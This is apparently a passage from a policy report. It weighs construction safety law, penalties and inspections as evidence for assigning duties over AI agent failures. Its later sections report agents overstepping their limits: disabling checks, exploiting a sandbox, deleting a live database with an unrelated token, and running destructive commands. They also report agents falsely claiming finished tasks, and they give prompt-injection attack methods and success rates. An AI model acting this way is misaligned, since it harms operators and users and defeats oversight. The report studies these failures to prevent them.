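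Long absences are probably the better measure, since a serious injury is harder to leave unreported. But the study has no figures from before 2009 and no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the new roles. The study concludes that the roles had no apparent effect on accident rates. It also cites earlier interviews and surveys in which Swedish coordinators had mixed experiences of the roles and it remained unclear what formal competence they needed. Although the accident data can't establish that the effect was weak, these earlier findings would make a weak effect unsurprising.

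### Britain: what duty holders thought

HSE has commissioned several studies of the British regulations, and most asked people for their views. *Improving the effectiveness of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 1994* used 25 structured interviews, three workshops and a review of trade literature and industry initiatives to find indicators for judging the next version of the law. A companion survey, *Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007*, asked duty holders about costs and attitudes before the law changed. Compliance cost none of them more than 2% of a project's value, and they were generally positive about the results.

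Researchers then piloted a method for evaluating the 2007 Regulations. HSE's *Evaluation of Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* reports that the regulations had met three of their objectives and partly met two. Respondents rated the benefits as moderate and the costs as moderate or lower, but some doubted that the regulations had reduced bureaucracy or improved information flow between project members.

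The main evaluation, published in 2012, was one of the largest HSE had done of any regulations. According to HSENI's *Proposals for the replacement of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations* (2014), a consultation paper from Northern Ireland's safety regulator, it used a substantial questionnaire, structured interviews, focus groups, open meetings and workshops. HSE also drew on an industry working group, informal submissions and feedback from its own inspectors. HSE's *Evaluation of the Construction (Design and Management) Regulations 2007* reports that design, management and site practices improved between 2006 and 2010, and that respondents rated the benefits of the regulations above their costs.

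These people know well how the regulations work in practice. They can tell whether a client now hands over its asbestos survey or whether meetings have become more useful, but they are much less able to judge how many accidents the regulations prevented. Van der Molen and colleagues cite a 2003 rate of about four work-related deaths per 100,000 British construction workers. At that rate, a firm with 100 workers would average one death every 250 years, so nobody who worked there could tell from experience whether a law had halved the risk. Some respondents also earn their living from the roles they are rating.

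The answers also depend on who gets the questionnaire. In 2010, two organisations representing construction clients commissioned their own research, and leading clients attacked the 2007 Regulations as a costly waste of time that had done little for safety. *Construction clients slam CDM safety regs* (Prior, 2010) reports that two thirds of the companies in that research had no knowledge of the regulations. Those companies can't have been using the regulations to improve safety, and they are probably under-represented among respondents to a long questionnaire on the subject.

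Later research on the principal designer has a similar limitation. In HSE's *Implementation of the Principal Designer Role within CDM 2015*, which the law firm DAC Beachcroft dates to June 2023 and says had 849 respondents, 51% rated the role's potential value to future projects as high. The study also found that principal designers varied in how well they carried out their legal functions, so the rating mostly reflects respondents' hopes for the role.

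### Official reviews since 2015

HSE published its first review of the 2015 Regulations in September 2020 and recommended keeping them. The second review, published in 2026, again concluded that they were "fit for purpose", according to Construction Management's *CDM 2015 ‘remains fit for purpose’, concludes HSE review*. It found that the duty-holder roles had helped to coordinate health and safety. Coordination is a sensible measure because the law works through it, but better coordination does not by itself show that injuries fell. The lawyer Evans points out in *CDM 2015 review* that the death rate in British construction remains well above the average for all industries.

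*CDM 2015 where are we now*, from the Royal Society for the Prevention of Accidents (RoSPA), reports that self-reported construction injuries fell from 3,080 to 2,500 per 100,000 workers between 2015 and 2025, with no matching fall across the economy. This is better evidence than the opinion surveys, because workers reported the injuries themselves rather than relying on employers to do so, and the wider economy provides a rough comparison. But construction may have been improving faster than other industries before 2015, and RoSPA itself calls the cause debatable. The 2015 Regulations also only rearranged duties that had existed for twenty years, so even if the new arrangement helped, the figure could not show what the original duties achieved.

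The reviews are more informative about why a named role can fail. Under the 1994 Regulations, a "planning supervisor" coordinated safety at the design stage, and HSENI lists the failure of that role among the reasons for reform. The CDM co-ordinator replaced it in 2007. Clients often appointed co-ordinators too late and gave them too few resources, and many co-ordinators remained outside the design team. A later role, the principal designer, was given control over the design phase to solve these problems. Gooding's *CDM a decade on*, a safety consultant's account of the second review, reports that clients often appoint the principal designer just before construction starts. Some people offer the service cheaply after a brief training course. Many clients still believe they can delegate their own duties entirely.

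So late appointments continued after two redesigns of the role. The same could easily happen with AI agents. Even if the law had required the property company in the gas alarm case to appoint a safety coordinator, appointing one after the agent had access to the alarms would have achieved little.

Firm size also seems to matter. HSENI reported in 2014 that larger firms had made significant progress and that most construction deaths now occurred on sites with fewer than 15 workers, a reversal of the historical pattern. Perhaps the regulations suited organisations that already had managers and written procedures and did less for a builder with two employees. HSENI suggests another explanation, that larger firms were often pursuing best practice for its own sake and went beyond what the law required. In either case, duties that a large software company can manage may not work for a small business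 that uses its agent.

Accident rates are even less help in judging the offshore safety case. Its main purpose is to prevent disasters like Piper Alpha, which were already rare before the law changed, so a long run of years without one could be due to good safety cases or to luck. An evaluator would have to look at smaller events that might have led to a disaster, such as gas leaks, and at whether operators fixed the weaknesses they found while writing their safety cases. Leak records can mislead, though, because an operator that takes leaks more seriously may also record more of them. If the worst failures of AI agents are equally rare, counting them will be just as uninformative.

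### The Cochrane review

*Interventions to reduce injuries in construction workers*, a 2018 systematic review from the health research organisation Cochrane, looked for studies of any kind of safety measure and found 17 that met its standards. Fourteen were interrupted time series, three were controlled before-and-after studies, and none was a randomised trial.

Nine of the time series examined new or changed safety regulations for construction sites. On average, injuries changed by −0.33 on the review's scale in the first year, where a negative number means fewer injuries. But the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.08 to 1.41, which includes both a substantial fall and a substantial rise. The effect on the longer-term trend was −0.03, with an interval from −0.30 to 0.24.

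The results of the nine studies were also inconsistent. I², a standard measure of inconsistency, was 98%, meaning almost all the variation in the results reflected something other than chance. Some regulations may have worked and others not, or the studies may have differed in how well they measured injuries, and in either case the average is not very informative. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as very low, mainly because other changes could have happened at the same time as each regulation.

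In the 2012 version of the same review, van der Molen and colleagues found a small but statistically significant increase in injuries across seven studies of regulation. The increase disappeared once the review included nine studies. Because the result is this unstable, the current version doesn't show that safety laws have no effect, just as the 2012 version didn't show that they cause injuries.

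The review did find some evidence for measures inside companies. One company's injuries fell after it ran a broad safety campaign, and they kept falling. Subsidies for safer scaffolding also looked promising. Before the subsidy, recipients' rate of injuries from falls was almost four times that of non-recipients, and afterwards the rates were about equal. But only one study examined the subsidies, and companies with unusually bad records often improve anyway. Cochrane concludes that regulation needs additional strategies to get employers and workers to follow it.

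The category is also too broad for this question because it covers regulations that set safety and health requirements for sites, whether or not they named new duty holders. Evidence about rules that require a specific precaution, such as trench supports, may not apply to rules that assign responsibility for working out what to do, such as a requirement that the client appoint a coordinator.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review from 2022, reports that some researchers criticize Cochrane's method for paying too little attention to context and applying its inclusion criteria too rigidly for research in real workplaces. The criticism has some merit, because a study that records only the date of a law and the number of injuries can't show whether anyone obeyed the law. More detail about each workplace would help explain the results, though it would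 not replace a comparison group. The evidence is also weak outside construction. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Occupational safety and health interventions* (2025), a review of 53 reviews covering workplace safety in general, begins by noting that existing reviews are limited and uneven in quality.

### Do design duties need more time?

Supporters of design duties can reply that these studies measured results too soon. The 1994 Regulations could influence new designs, but they could not remove fragile roof lights from a warehouse built in 1970. Most buildings repaired or cleaned in a given year were designed long before, so a better design standard would reduce maintenance accidents only over decades, and a study that stops after five or ten years would miss most of the benefit.

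This is a good argument for designers' duties, but it covers only part of the law. A client's duty to allow enough time, or a coordinator's duty to keep two trades from working above each other, should affect the next project, so if those duties worked well, some improvement ought to appear within a few years. The argument also makes the law hard to test, because supporters can always say the benefits are still to come.

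The reply depends on the claim that design contributes to many accidents. According to HSM, better planning of a design or project could have prevented around 60% of accidents, and the European directive's preamble made a similar claim about design and planning. Neither claim isolates the effect of design, since planning includes decisions about timetables and the order of work.

More direct evidence comes from reviews of individual accidents. HSE's *Peer review of analysis of specialist group reports* examined randomly selected incidents to see what designers could have done. It concluded that the thinking behind the 1994 Regulations was sound and that designers "can and should do more". HSE also commissioned a broader study of accident causes, published in 2003. According to O'Reilly's *Pre-2007 research by the HSE into construction accidents*, the study found that clients and designers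 gave too little thought to safety despite their legal obligations, and that firms treated safety plans and risk assessments as a paper exercise.

The incidents were selected at random, so nobody picked them to make a point. But a reviewer who already knows that a worker fell through a roof light can easily think of a design without one, while the architect faced hundreds of choices and did not know which would matter. Reviews of accidents also leave out similarly designed buildings where nobody fell, so they can't show how much a design feature raises the risk. And most accidents have several causes. A stronger roof light, a net or a better briefing might have prevented the same fall, so a reviewer could attribute it to the designer, the principal contractor or the employer.

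The studies support the idea that designers can prevent accidents, but they also suggest that a legal duty alone did not get enough designers to do so. Designers had been under a legal duty since 1995, and years later the reviewers still found many avoidable risks in their work. HSE's *The commercial case for applying CDM* cites the review of incidents as evidence that many designers were missing the opportunities the regulations gave them.

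If a duty on integrators of AI agents prevents accidents, the effect should appear much sooner than it could in construction. An integrator that separates the permission for radiators from the permission for gas alarms, for example, can often deliver the change to every existing customer in a single update. Researchers can detect the effect only if someone starts recording incidents consistently before the duty begins. Applying the duty to some groups of firms earlier than others would also provide the comparison group that the European studies lacked.

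## Did tougher penalties and inspections reduce accidents?

Naming duty holders may have had little visible effect on accidents because many of them had little to fear if they neglected their duties. A government can respond with harsher penalties or more inspections. In 2022, South Korea made senior managers criminally liable for deaths at work, but researchers found no clear fall in deaths or injuries over the next two years. The evidence for inspections is better. In several American studies, workplaces had fewer injuries after an inspection, although the improvement was usually modest.

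### Whom South Korea's law punishes

On 29 April 2020, a fire killed 38 workers at a cold-storage warehouse under construction in South Korea. The owner and the builder received little or no punishment because the victims worked for contractors and subcontractors, according to *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea* (Kang, 2022). Chief executives often escaped punishment too. Kim (2024) explains that companies delegated safety work to site and plant managers, so the chief executive did not count as the offender under the older safety law.

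Public anger led to the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which puts duties on a company's "responsible managing officer". This is either the person who represents the business and has authority over all of it, or someone in charge of safety at a corresponding level. The officer must set up a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, carry out official orders and make sure the company can comply with other safety laws. The duties extend to contractors' workers if the company actually controls the place or equipment they use.

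If a breach of these duties leads to a death, the manager faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to one billion won, or both. The company also faces a fine of up to five billion won unless it supervised the matter properly. Penalties are lower if two people need at least six months' treatment after the same accident, or if three develop certain occupational diseases from the same cause within a year. A company may also have to pay victims up to five times their losses if the breach was deliberate or grossly negligent.

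All these penalties apply only after a serious accident. A manager who never sets up a safety system commits no crime under this law until someone dies or several people suffer serious harm, and prosecutors must then link the missing system to the accident. Inspectors can still enforce the older safety law before an accident happens.

The law took effect on 27 January 2022 for businesses with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth at least five billion won. Smaller ones got a two-year delay. A bill to extend it failed, and the law reached another 830,000 workplaces on 27 January 2024, according to Asia Economy's *8.3 Million Jobs at 830,000 Small Businesses at Risk*. Businesses with fewer than five employees remain exempt.

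### What happened to deaths and injuries

The delay for small firms gave researchers a comparison group, which most studies of the European directive lacked. In the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, Park, Woo and Lee used difference-in-differences to compare covered and uncovered enterprises from 2017 to 2023. They measured how much the outcome changed in each group after the law and treated the difference between the two changes as the law's effect. To do this, they had to assume that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the law.

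Park and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in injuries or deaths nationwide. In construction, however, occupational disease rates fell in covered enterprises relative to uncovered ones (β = −0.067, p < 0.015), which the researchers consider an early sign of prevention. But many occupational diseases take years to develop, so a fall within two years could also mean that fewer workers claimed compensation or fewer claims succeeded.

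Two years is a short time to judge a law that requires companies to build new management systems. The comparison may also understate the law's effect, because some small firms may have prepared early, knowing that it would soon apply to them. Large companies had duties towards the employees of small contractors working on their premises, so workers in the "uncovered" group may have benefited as well. The comparison group may even include some covered workplaces, if the accident statistics sort workplaces by their own headcount. In January 2026 the Supreme Court of Korea (2026) rejected the argument that a factory fell outside the law's first phase because it had fewer than 50 workers.

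Deaths are probably a better measure of workplace safety in South Korea than injuries. *Association between the safety climate and occupational injury*, a study of Korean workers, warns that many workplaces avoid reporting injuries, often to escape punishment or keep insurance costs down. A harsher law could give workplaces more reason not to report injuries, which would make the injury figures look better without making anyone safer.

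Fatal accidents were already falling before the law took effect, from 7.86 per 100,000 workers in 2011 to 4.31 in 2021, according to Kang. Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites* reports that deaths then fell from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023. The labour ministry declined to credit the law, because the fall came from workplaces with fewer than 50 employees, which the law did not yet cover, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun. A broader count that includes deaths from disease hardly changed, from 2,080 in 2021 to 2,098 in 2024, according to National Assembly Research Service figures in Asia Economy.

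The newest figures look much better. Xinhua's *S. Korea's industrial accident deaths hit record low in January-September* (2026) puts deaths in the first nine months of the year at 510 in 2022, 459 in 2023, 443 in 2024, 457 in 2025 and 366 in 2026. The 19.9% drop in 2026 was by far the largest. Deaths from falls decreased by 37.7%, but manufacturing deaths rose, partly because of a factory fire that killed 14 workers.

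It is hard to credit the 2021 law with much of a fall that came in its fifth year. Deaths had risen slightly in 2025, the year after the law reached small firms. The ministry had meanwhile stepped up its supervision of workplaces after President Lee Jae-myung declared a "war on industrial accidents", and NewsTomato's *3분기 산재 사망 첫 300명대…'역대 최저'* (2026) links this to the decline. The timing fits stricter inspection better than the threat of prison, but managers may also take that threat more seriously when inspectors visit more often. Businesses with fewer than five employees are still exempt from the law, but they probably differ too much from the rest to help separate the two effects. Deaths fell by similar proportions in workplaces with fewer than 50 employees (18.9%) and in larger ones (21.4%).

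Government safety spending and construction activity also changed during these years. Asia Economy, citing figures from an employers' forum, reports that the government's budget for preventing industrial accidents more than doubled, from 513 billion won in 2020 to 1,288 billion won in 2024. Bizhankook reports that the number of building projects started fell by about 24% in 2023 and 6% in 2024, which would reduce deaths on building sites under any law.

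Courts have also punished offenders more mildly than the law's wording suggests. Korea Pro's *South Korea's industrial accident disclosures flag contractor safety risks* (2026) counts 39 executives and managers whose convictions over serious accidents became final in the first half of 2026. One went to prison and 36 received suspended sentences. In October 2026 parliament added a financial penalty of up to 5% of operating profit for companies with repeated deaths (최, *'3명 이상 산재사망 영업익 5% 과징금' 국회 통과, 아리셀·안전공업에 적용하면?*, 2026). It is too new to have affected the figures.

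### Control over workers, and paperwork

Harsher punishment of managers might not reduce accidents even if courts always imposed it. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) use game theory to show that giving employers and executives more responsibility does not guarantee fewer accidents, because the effect depends on how much control they have over workers.

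An example that is not from Park and Hahn's model shows how this can happen. Suppose a warehouse can prevent forklift accidents in two ways: the driver can check carefully before reversing, and the company can post a lookout.

| Precautions | Yearly chance of an accident |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Lookout only | 3% |
| Driver's checks only | 2% |
| Both | 1% |

At first the company posts no lookout, to save on wages, and the driver checks carefully because nobody else is watching. The risk is 2%. When the penalty becomes harsher, the manager posts a lookout. The driver, who finds the checks tedious, stops doing them because someone else is now watching. The risk rises to 3%, even though the manager is taking more care. If the manager can see whether drivers check and can discipline those who don't, the risk falls to 1%.

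With other numbers, the lookout would reduce the risk even if the driver stopped checking, so the argument doesn't show that harsher punishment usually backfires, only that lawmakers have to consider what the punished person can control. The same problem could arise with AI agents if an operator's staff trust the integrator's safeguards and approve actions without reading them. A heavier penalty on the integrator would not make the staff read more carefully.

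Managers can also protect themselves without making anyone safer. Asia Economy's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reported in March 2022 that companies were preparing files to prove their compliance in case they were prosecuted. One construction safety manager said only the paperwork for headquarters had increased. Prosecutors have to show that a manager's breach led to the accident, so law firms were focusing their defence on whether it had.

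These are a few people's impressions from the law's first six weeks, and some of the paperwork may have been useful, since a safety management system needs some written records. Choi's *One Year Since Implementation* reports a survey in which the share of companies able to respond to the law rose from 31% to 61% in its first year, though four in ten still did not understand it. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that the share of workplaces carrying out risk assessments rose from 33.8% in 2019 to 71.8% in 2023. But an inspector would have to look at the machines to find out whether a completed assessment meant that someone had repaired a dangerous one or only filled in a form.

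### What inspections achieve

Inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors tend to visit dangerous workplaces. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones can therefore make inspections look harmful. Comparing injuries before and after a visit can make inspections look too good, since an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one even without an inspection. Inspectors also often make firms keep fuller injury records, which raises the number of recorded injuries.

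Researchers could avoid these problems in California because its safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible for inspection. It counted injuries using workers' compensation claims instead of the firms' own logs, because inspections should not directly affect claims.

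Injury rates fell by 9.4% in the inspected workplaces relative to the others (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). Inspections did not detectably reduce employment or sales or put firms out of business. Levine (2012) added in testimony to Congress that the improvement seemed to last at least five years.

The US Department of Labor's review of the evidence disagrees with Levine's description of the study as a randomised trial. The researchers did not know which firms had been in the lottery but not selected, so they had to find similar firms for comparison. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected firms they visited. The department rates the evidence of cause and effect as moderate, noting that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. This is still better evidence than any of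 the before-and-after comparisons of the European directive.

A larger study drew on a federal programme that used lotteries to choose which dangerous workplaces outside construction to inspect. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, Arnold Ventures, covers 13,251 workplaces from 2001 to 2010. In the preplanned analysis, being chosen for inspection reduced injuries that caused absence from work by 3% over about four years. About 80% of the chosen workplaces were inspected, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07).

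A later paper by the same researchers, *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), estimates a larger effect, with each inspection preventing 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%. The longer period explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that the 4% figure compares inspected workplaces with a group in which about a quarter were also inspected within three years. The true effect could well lie between the two estimates.

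Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same programme by comparing workplaces just above a certain injury rate, which were much more likely to be inspected, with otherwise similar workplaces just below it. Near that cutoff, an inspection reduced cases involving absence, restricted work or a job transfer by about 20%. But the reduction appeared only in the first year after the inspection cycle, mostly in manufacturing, and other injury measures showed no effect. If improvements fade this quickly, inspecting a workplace once every ten years will do little to reduce injuries.

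Inspectors may improve safety by getting managers' attention as well as by finding particular violations. Mendeloff and Gray (2005) describe how an unexpected finding or a fine could lead managers to look at safety generally, including hazards that no rule covers. But American inspectors reach less than 1% of workplaces a year, according to *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2024). If inspections reduced injuries by 9% only in the workplaces visited, and those workplaces had average injury numbers, one year's visits would lower the national total by less than 0.1%. The national benefit therefore depends heavily on choosing dangerous workplaces and on whether the possibility of a visit makes other firms more careful. Levine's study could not measure that second effect.

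*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 review, covered 100 studies found by July 2015 and accepted a broader range of study designs than Cochrane did. It concludes that legislation helps to prevent accidents but has smaller effects than the best measures inside workplaces. Enforcement has even smaller effects but works more consistently than legislation. Both could prevent many injuries in total because they reach so many workers.

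Engineering controls, such as fitting machine guards or removing a dangerous substance, worked best, particularly when nobody at the workplace had to decide whether to use them. In the gas alarm case, the property company had to switch on the approval step for safety equipment. By analogy, an agent that cannot turn off a gas alarm would be safer than one with an optional approval step.

### A duty that no one checks

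Penalties, liability and inspections work at different times, and each requires someone to prove something different.

| Measure | When it applies | What someone must prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalties on senior managers | After a serious accident | The manager broke a duty, and the breach led to the accident | The manager may have little control over the cause, or may spend effort on a legal defence |
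| Strict liability | After harm | A defective product caused the harm, whatever care the firm took | The firm may be unable to pay |
| Routine inspection | Before or after harm | A breach exists at the time of the visit | Inspectors reach few workplaces and need to know what to look for |

Defensive paperwork is much less useful under strict liability, or when inspectors compare the documents with the equipment. Kang criticises Korean inspections for counting violations instead of concentrating on the main causes of accidents, and doubts that Korea can reach European levels of safety unless this changes.

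If a safety duty carries severe penalties but nobody inspects for compliance, most managers who neglect it go unpunished. Deaths are so rare at any one firm that its manager could ignore the duty for a whole career and probably never be prosecuted. Inspectors can act on the same neglect before anyone dies, but inspections must also carry consequences. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that American laws against retaliatory firing, such as firing a worker for claiming injury compensation, improved safety only if the penalties for employers who broke them were strong enough.

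If the law had merely required the property company to supervise its agent properly, perhaps nobody would have examined the agent's settings until the gas leak. An inspector or auditor could have discovered on any day before then that the approval step was switched off. Authorities could probably check these settings more cheaply than they check scaffolding, since a firm can send its configuration and logs without a visit. But the inspector would need to know that the permission for radiators also covered gas alarms, and would need a rule stating which firm had to separate the two.

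## Which party can prevent which agent failures?

Requiring the property company to switch on its approval step would protect only that company's tenants. A separate permission for gas alarms would be a better precaution because it would protect every customer's tenants, but a rule aimed only at the property company would not require it. To assign duties well, lawmakers need to know which firm can foresee each kind of failure, which can stop it, and at what cost.

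The legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, whom Reed and colleagues cite, argue that holding a party accountable is coherent only if it has both knowledge and control. The firms behind an agent often have one without the other. Reed and colleagues say an operator may not know about a risk because a supplier keeps it confidential, because the supplier hasn't noticed it, or because it arises only when several suppliers' components interact.

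Most agent failures start in one of five ways. The model misjudges a situation or takes an unacceptable shortcut, the agent obeys instructions planted in something it reads, the agent's permissions are too broad, the operator sets a poor goal or skips its review, or components that work on their own fail in combination. One accident can involve several of these, as the gas alarm did.

### Poor judgement and unacceptable shortcuts

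In 2025 Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, with instructions to stock what employees wanted, set prices and make a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second AI agent acting as "CEO", it did much better in Anthropic's offices. But it lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's offices, where it ordered live fish and gave away a games console.

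A developer can foresee that its model will sometimes misjudge prices, and can train it to do so less often. Training is expensive and never removes every error, though each improvement reaches all the developer's customers. An integrator can prevent this failure much more cheaply, with a few lines of ordinary code that reject any price below cost. But the integrator needs the operator to say which limits matter, because a shop may want to sell old stock at a loss.

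A model can also understand the goal but pursue it by means that nobody would have approved, such as disabling a check that blocks it. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it found such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses) it monitored, and that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue an independent goal. An outside tester also saw the model exploit a weakness in its sandbox, an isolated test environment, to read files elsewhere. Anthropic rated that incident as low severity. The July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was far more serious.

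At a rate of 0.01%, a business whose agents produce a million completions could still see up to 100 cases if its use resembled what Anthropic monitored. The developer is the most likely to notice the pattern because it can monitor many completions at once. But it can't tell whether a disabled check protected a spreadsheet or a boiler room, so it depends on the integrator to block the agent from taking dangerous actions.

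### Instructions planted in emails and web pages

Researchers have measured indirect prompt injection more thoroughly than the other failures. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to get 13 leading models to obey planted instructions. The 41 scenarios covered coding, operating a computer and using tools such as email and home automation. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it. One attack made an agent mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

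All 13 models obeyed some of the planted instructions. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and more capable models were not reliably safer. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on several companies' models, so an operator can't count on avoiding them by switching supplier.

These rates don't show how often hostile emails take over agents in practice. Dziemian and colleagues treat them as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because the attackers could see the agent's conversation before writing and knew which action they had to trigger. But an attacker who can send one email can usually send two hundred, and repeated attempts make success much more likely. VentureBeat reports figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports figures for the later Claude Opus 5.

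| Test | Tries | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 in the same Gray Swan test | 15 | 2.0% |

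With Opus 4.6, the setting mattered far more than the safeguards. The integrator normally chooses the setting, so it can lower the risk considerably by limiting an agent to a narrow set of commands when the task doesn't require access to a whole computer. The results also suggest that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. More than a fifth of attacks still failed after 200 tries, whereas about 98% would have succeeded within 20 if every try had an independent 17.8% chance of success. An integrator that tests its own agent could find the tasks that are easiest to attack and restrict those first.

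Defences have improved quickly. The Decoder reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 scenarios where it used a web browser. ClawSouls' *The most exciting line was buried in a system card* quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who says the success rate of attacks is about zero when the company combines the model's training with software that detects planted instructions and with Auto Mode, a feature of its coding agent Claude Code.

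But most of that combination belongs to Anthropic's product, and other companies that build on the model don't automatically get it. In a related test of harmful user requests, Anthropic found that Opus 5 did better on the company's own website, with its standing safety instructions, than through the bare programming interface that other firms use. The security company NeuralTrust reports that Anthropic recommends these firms add comparable safeguards. An integrator that saw the "zero" and connected only the model could end up with an agent that has much weaker protection than the one Anthropic tested.

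The integrator can prevent the worst outcomes by leaving out the dangerous command, which works whatever the success rate. In the gas alarm case, this would be slightly less convenient, because someone would have to turn the detection off by hand before a boiler service.

### What integrators disclose

An operator choosing an agent needs to know how the finished product performed in tests like these. The AI Agent Index suggests that most operators can't find out. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of public safety information on each of 30 agents, 240 items in all, and found nothing for 135. They found no internal safety results for 25 agents and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

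Only four agents had a system card, a developer's report on safety testing, that covered the agent itself and not just the model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that train their own models. Customers have the most settings to choose on the platforms where businesses build agents, but these platforms also had the largest gaps in safety information, with 66% of the items missing, compared with 44% for chat products.

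Companies may have run tests without publishing them. Staufer and colleagues relied on public sources and correspondence, and only four companies gave substantive replies. Some firms may show results privately to large customers, but a property company with a few buildings is unlikely to see them.

Some agents also lack adequate emergency controls. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way to pause or stop them, while four that could run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, the only options were to stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. An operator will hesitate to do either over one suspicious action, so the integrator's design affects how well the operator can intervene.

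### A database lost in nine seconds

In late April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which sells software to car rental businesses. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the hosting company Railway stored the data. In this report's terms, PocketOS was the operator, Cursor's maker was the integrator, Anthropic was the model developer and Railway was a tool supplier.

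The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) reports that it tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume instead of asking for help. According to a post listed on bubbles.town, the agent could do this because it had found an access token, a kind of password for software, in a file unrelated to the task. Someone had created the token for adding and removing web domains, but it also allowed the deletion of live data. Railway's system required no confirmation, and it kept the volume's backups inside the same volume, so they were deleted too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage.

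In his X post *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), blamed "systemic failures" at two vendors. The "confession" was the agent's list of the safety rules it had broken. It is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, since a model can produce a plausible explanation that need not reflect what happened inside it. Many readers blamed Crane instead, and one such verdict became the headline of Baba Aissa (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault").

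Railway at first indicated that it could not recover the data. It then restored the data and extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to more cases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. Tom's Hardware found no such statements from Cursor or Anthropic.

All four firms could have prevented the loss, some much more easily than others. Anthropic could train its models to stop and ask more often, which would help everyone, but the models might still sometimes act without asking. Cursor could require approval before any command that deletes live data, though this would sometimes interrupt users. PocketOS could have kept a recent backup with another company. It could also have moved the token out of the agent's reach, but would have done so only if somebody there had realised what the token could do. Railway could offer tokens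 that work for one purpose only, and it could delay deletions. The delay looks like the best option because it is easy to add, protects every customer and works whatever the reason for the mistake.

Other operators have reported similar losses. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes a case in which an agent with access to a production server wiped a finished season. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells security software, and its count omits agents that ran without trouble, but the cases show that agents would still cause a good deal of harm even with defences against planted instructions.

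### Sound components that fail together

Windows lets users create a "junction", a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. If a command that deletes a folder and its contents follows a junction, it can erase files that the user never meant to touch. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes a large loss to this kind of error. The agent was allegedly Claude Code, and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports that the deletion took 103 seconds.

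Every firm may be unaware of the danger before such an accident. The supplier of each component can test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The integrator has the best chance of finding the problem, by running the complete agent on a copy of the operator's systems. But it can't try every combination, and customers keep changing their systems afterwards, so testing gets expensive quickly. Making actions reversible costs less and doesn't require anyone to predict the accident. That works for deleted files, though it would not have helped the tenant in the gas alarm case.

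### Poor goals and missing review

The operator sets the goal and decides how closely its staff watch the agent, so it seems the obvious party to answer for both. But reviewers also need to see what the agent actually did, which depends on other parties.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own email accounts, long-term memory and control of a virtual computer. Twenty researchers interacted with them for two weeks, some as ordinary users and some as attackers. The agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, disclosed sensitive information, ran destructive commands and used up computing resources in endless loops. Agents sometimes reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. During a conflict over confidentiality, one agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program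 without properly checking that the information was gone.

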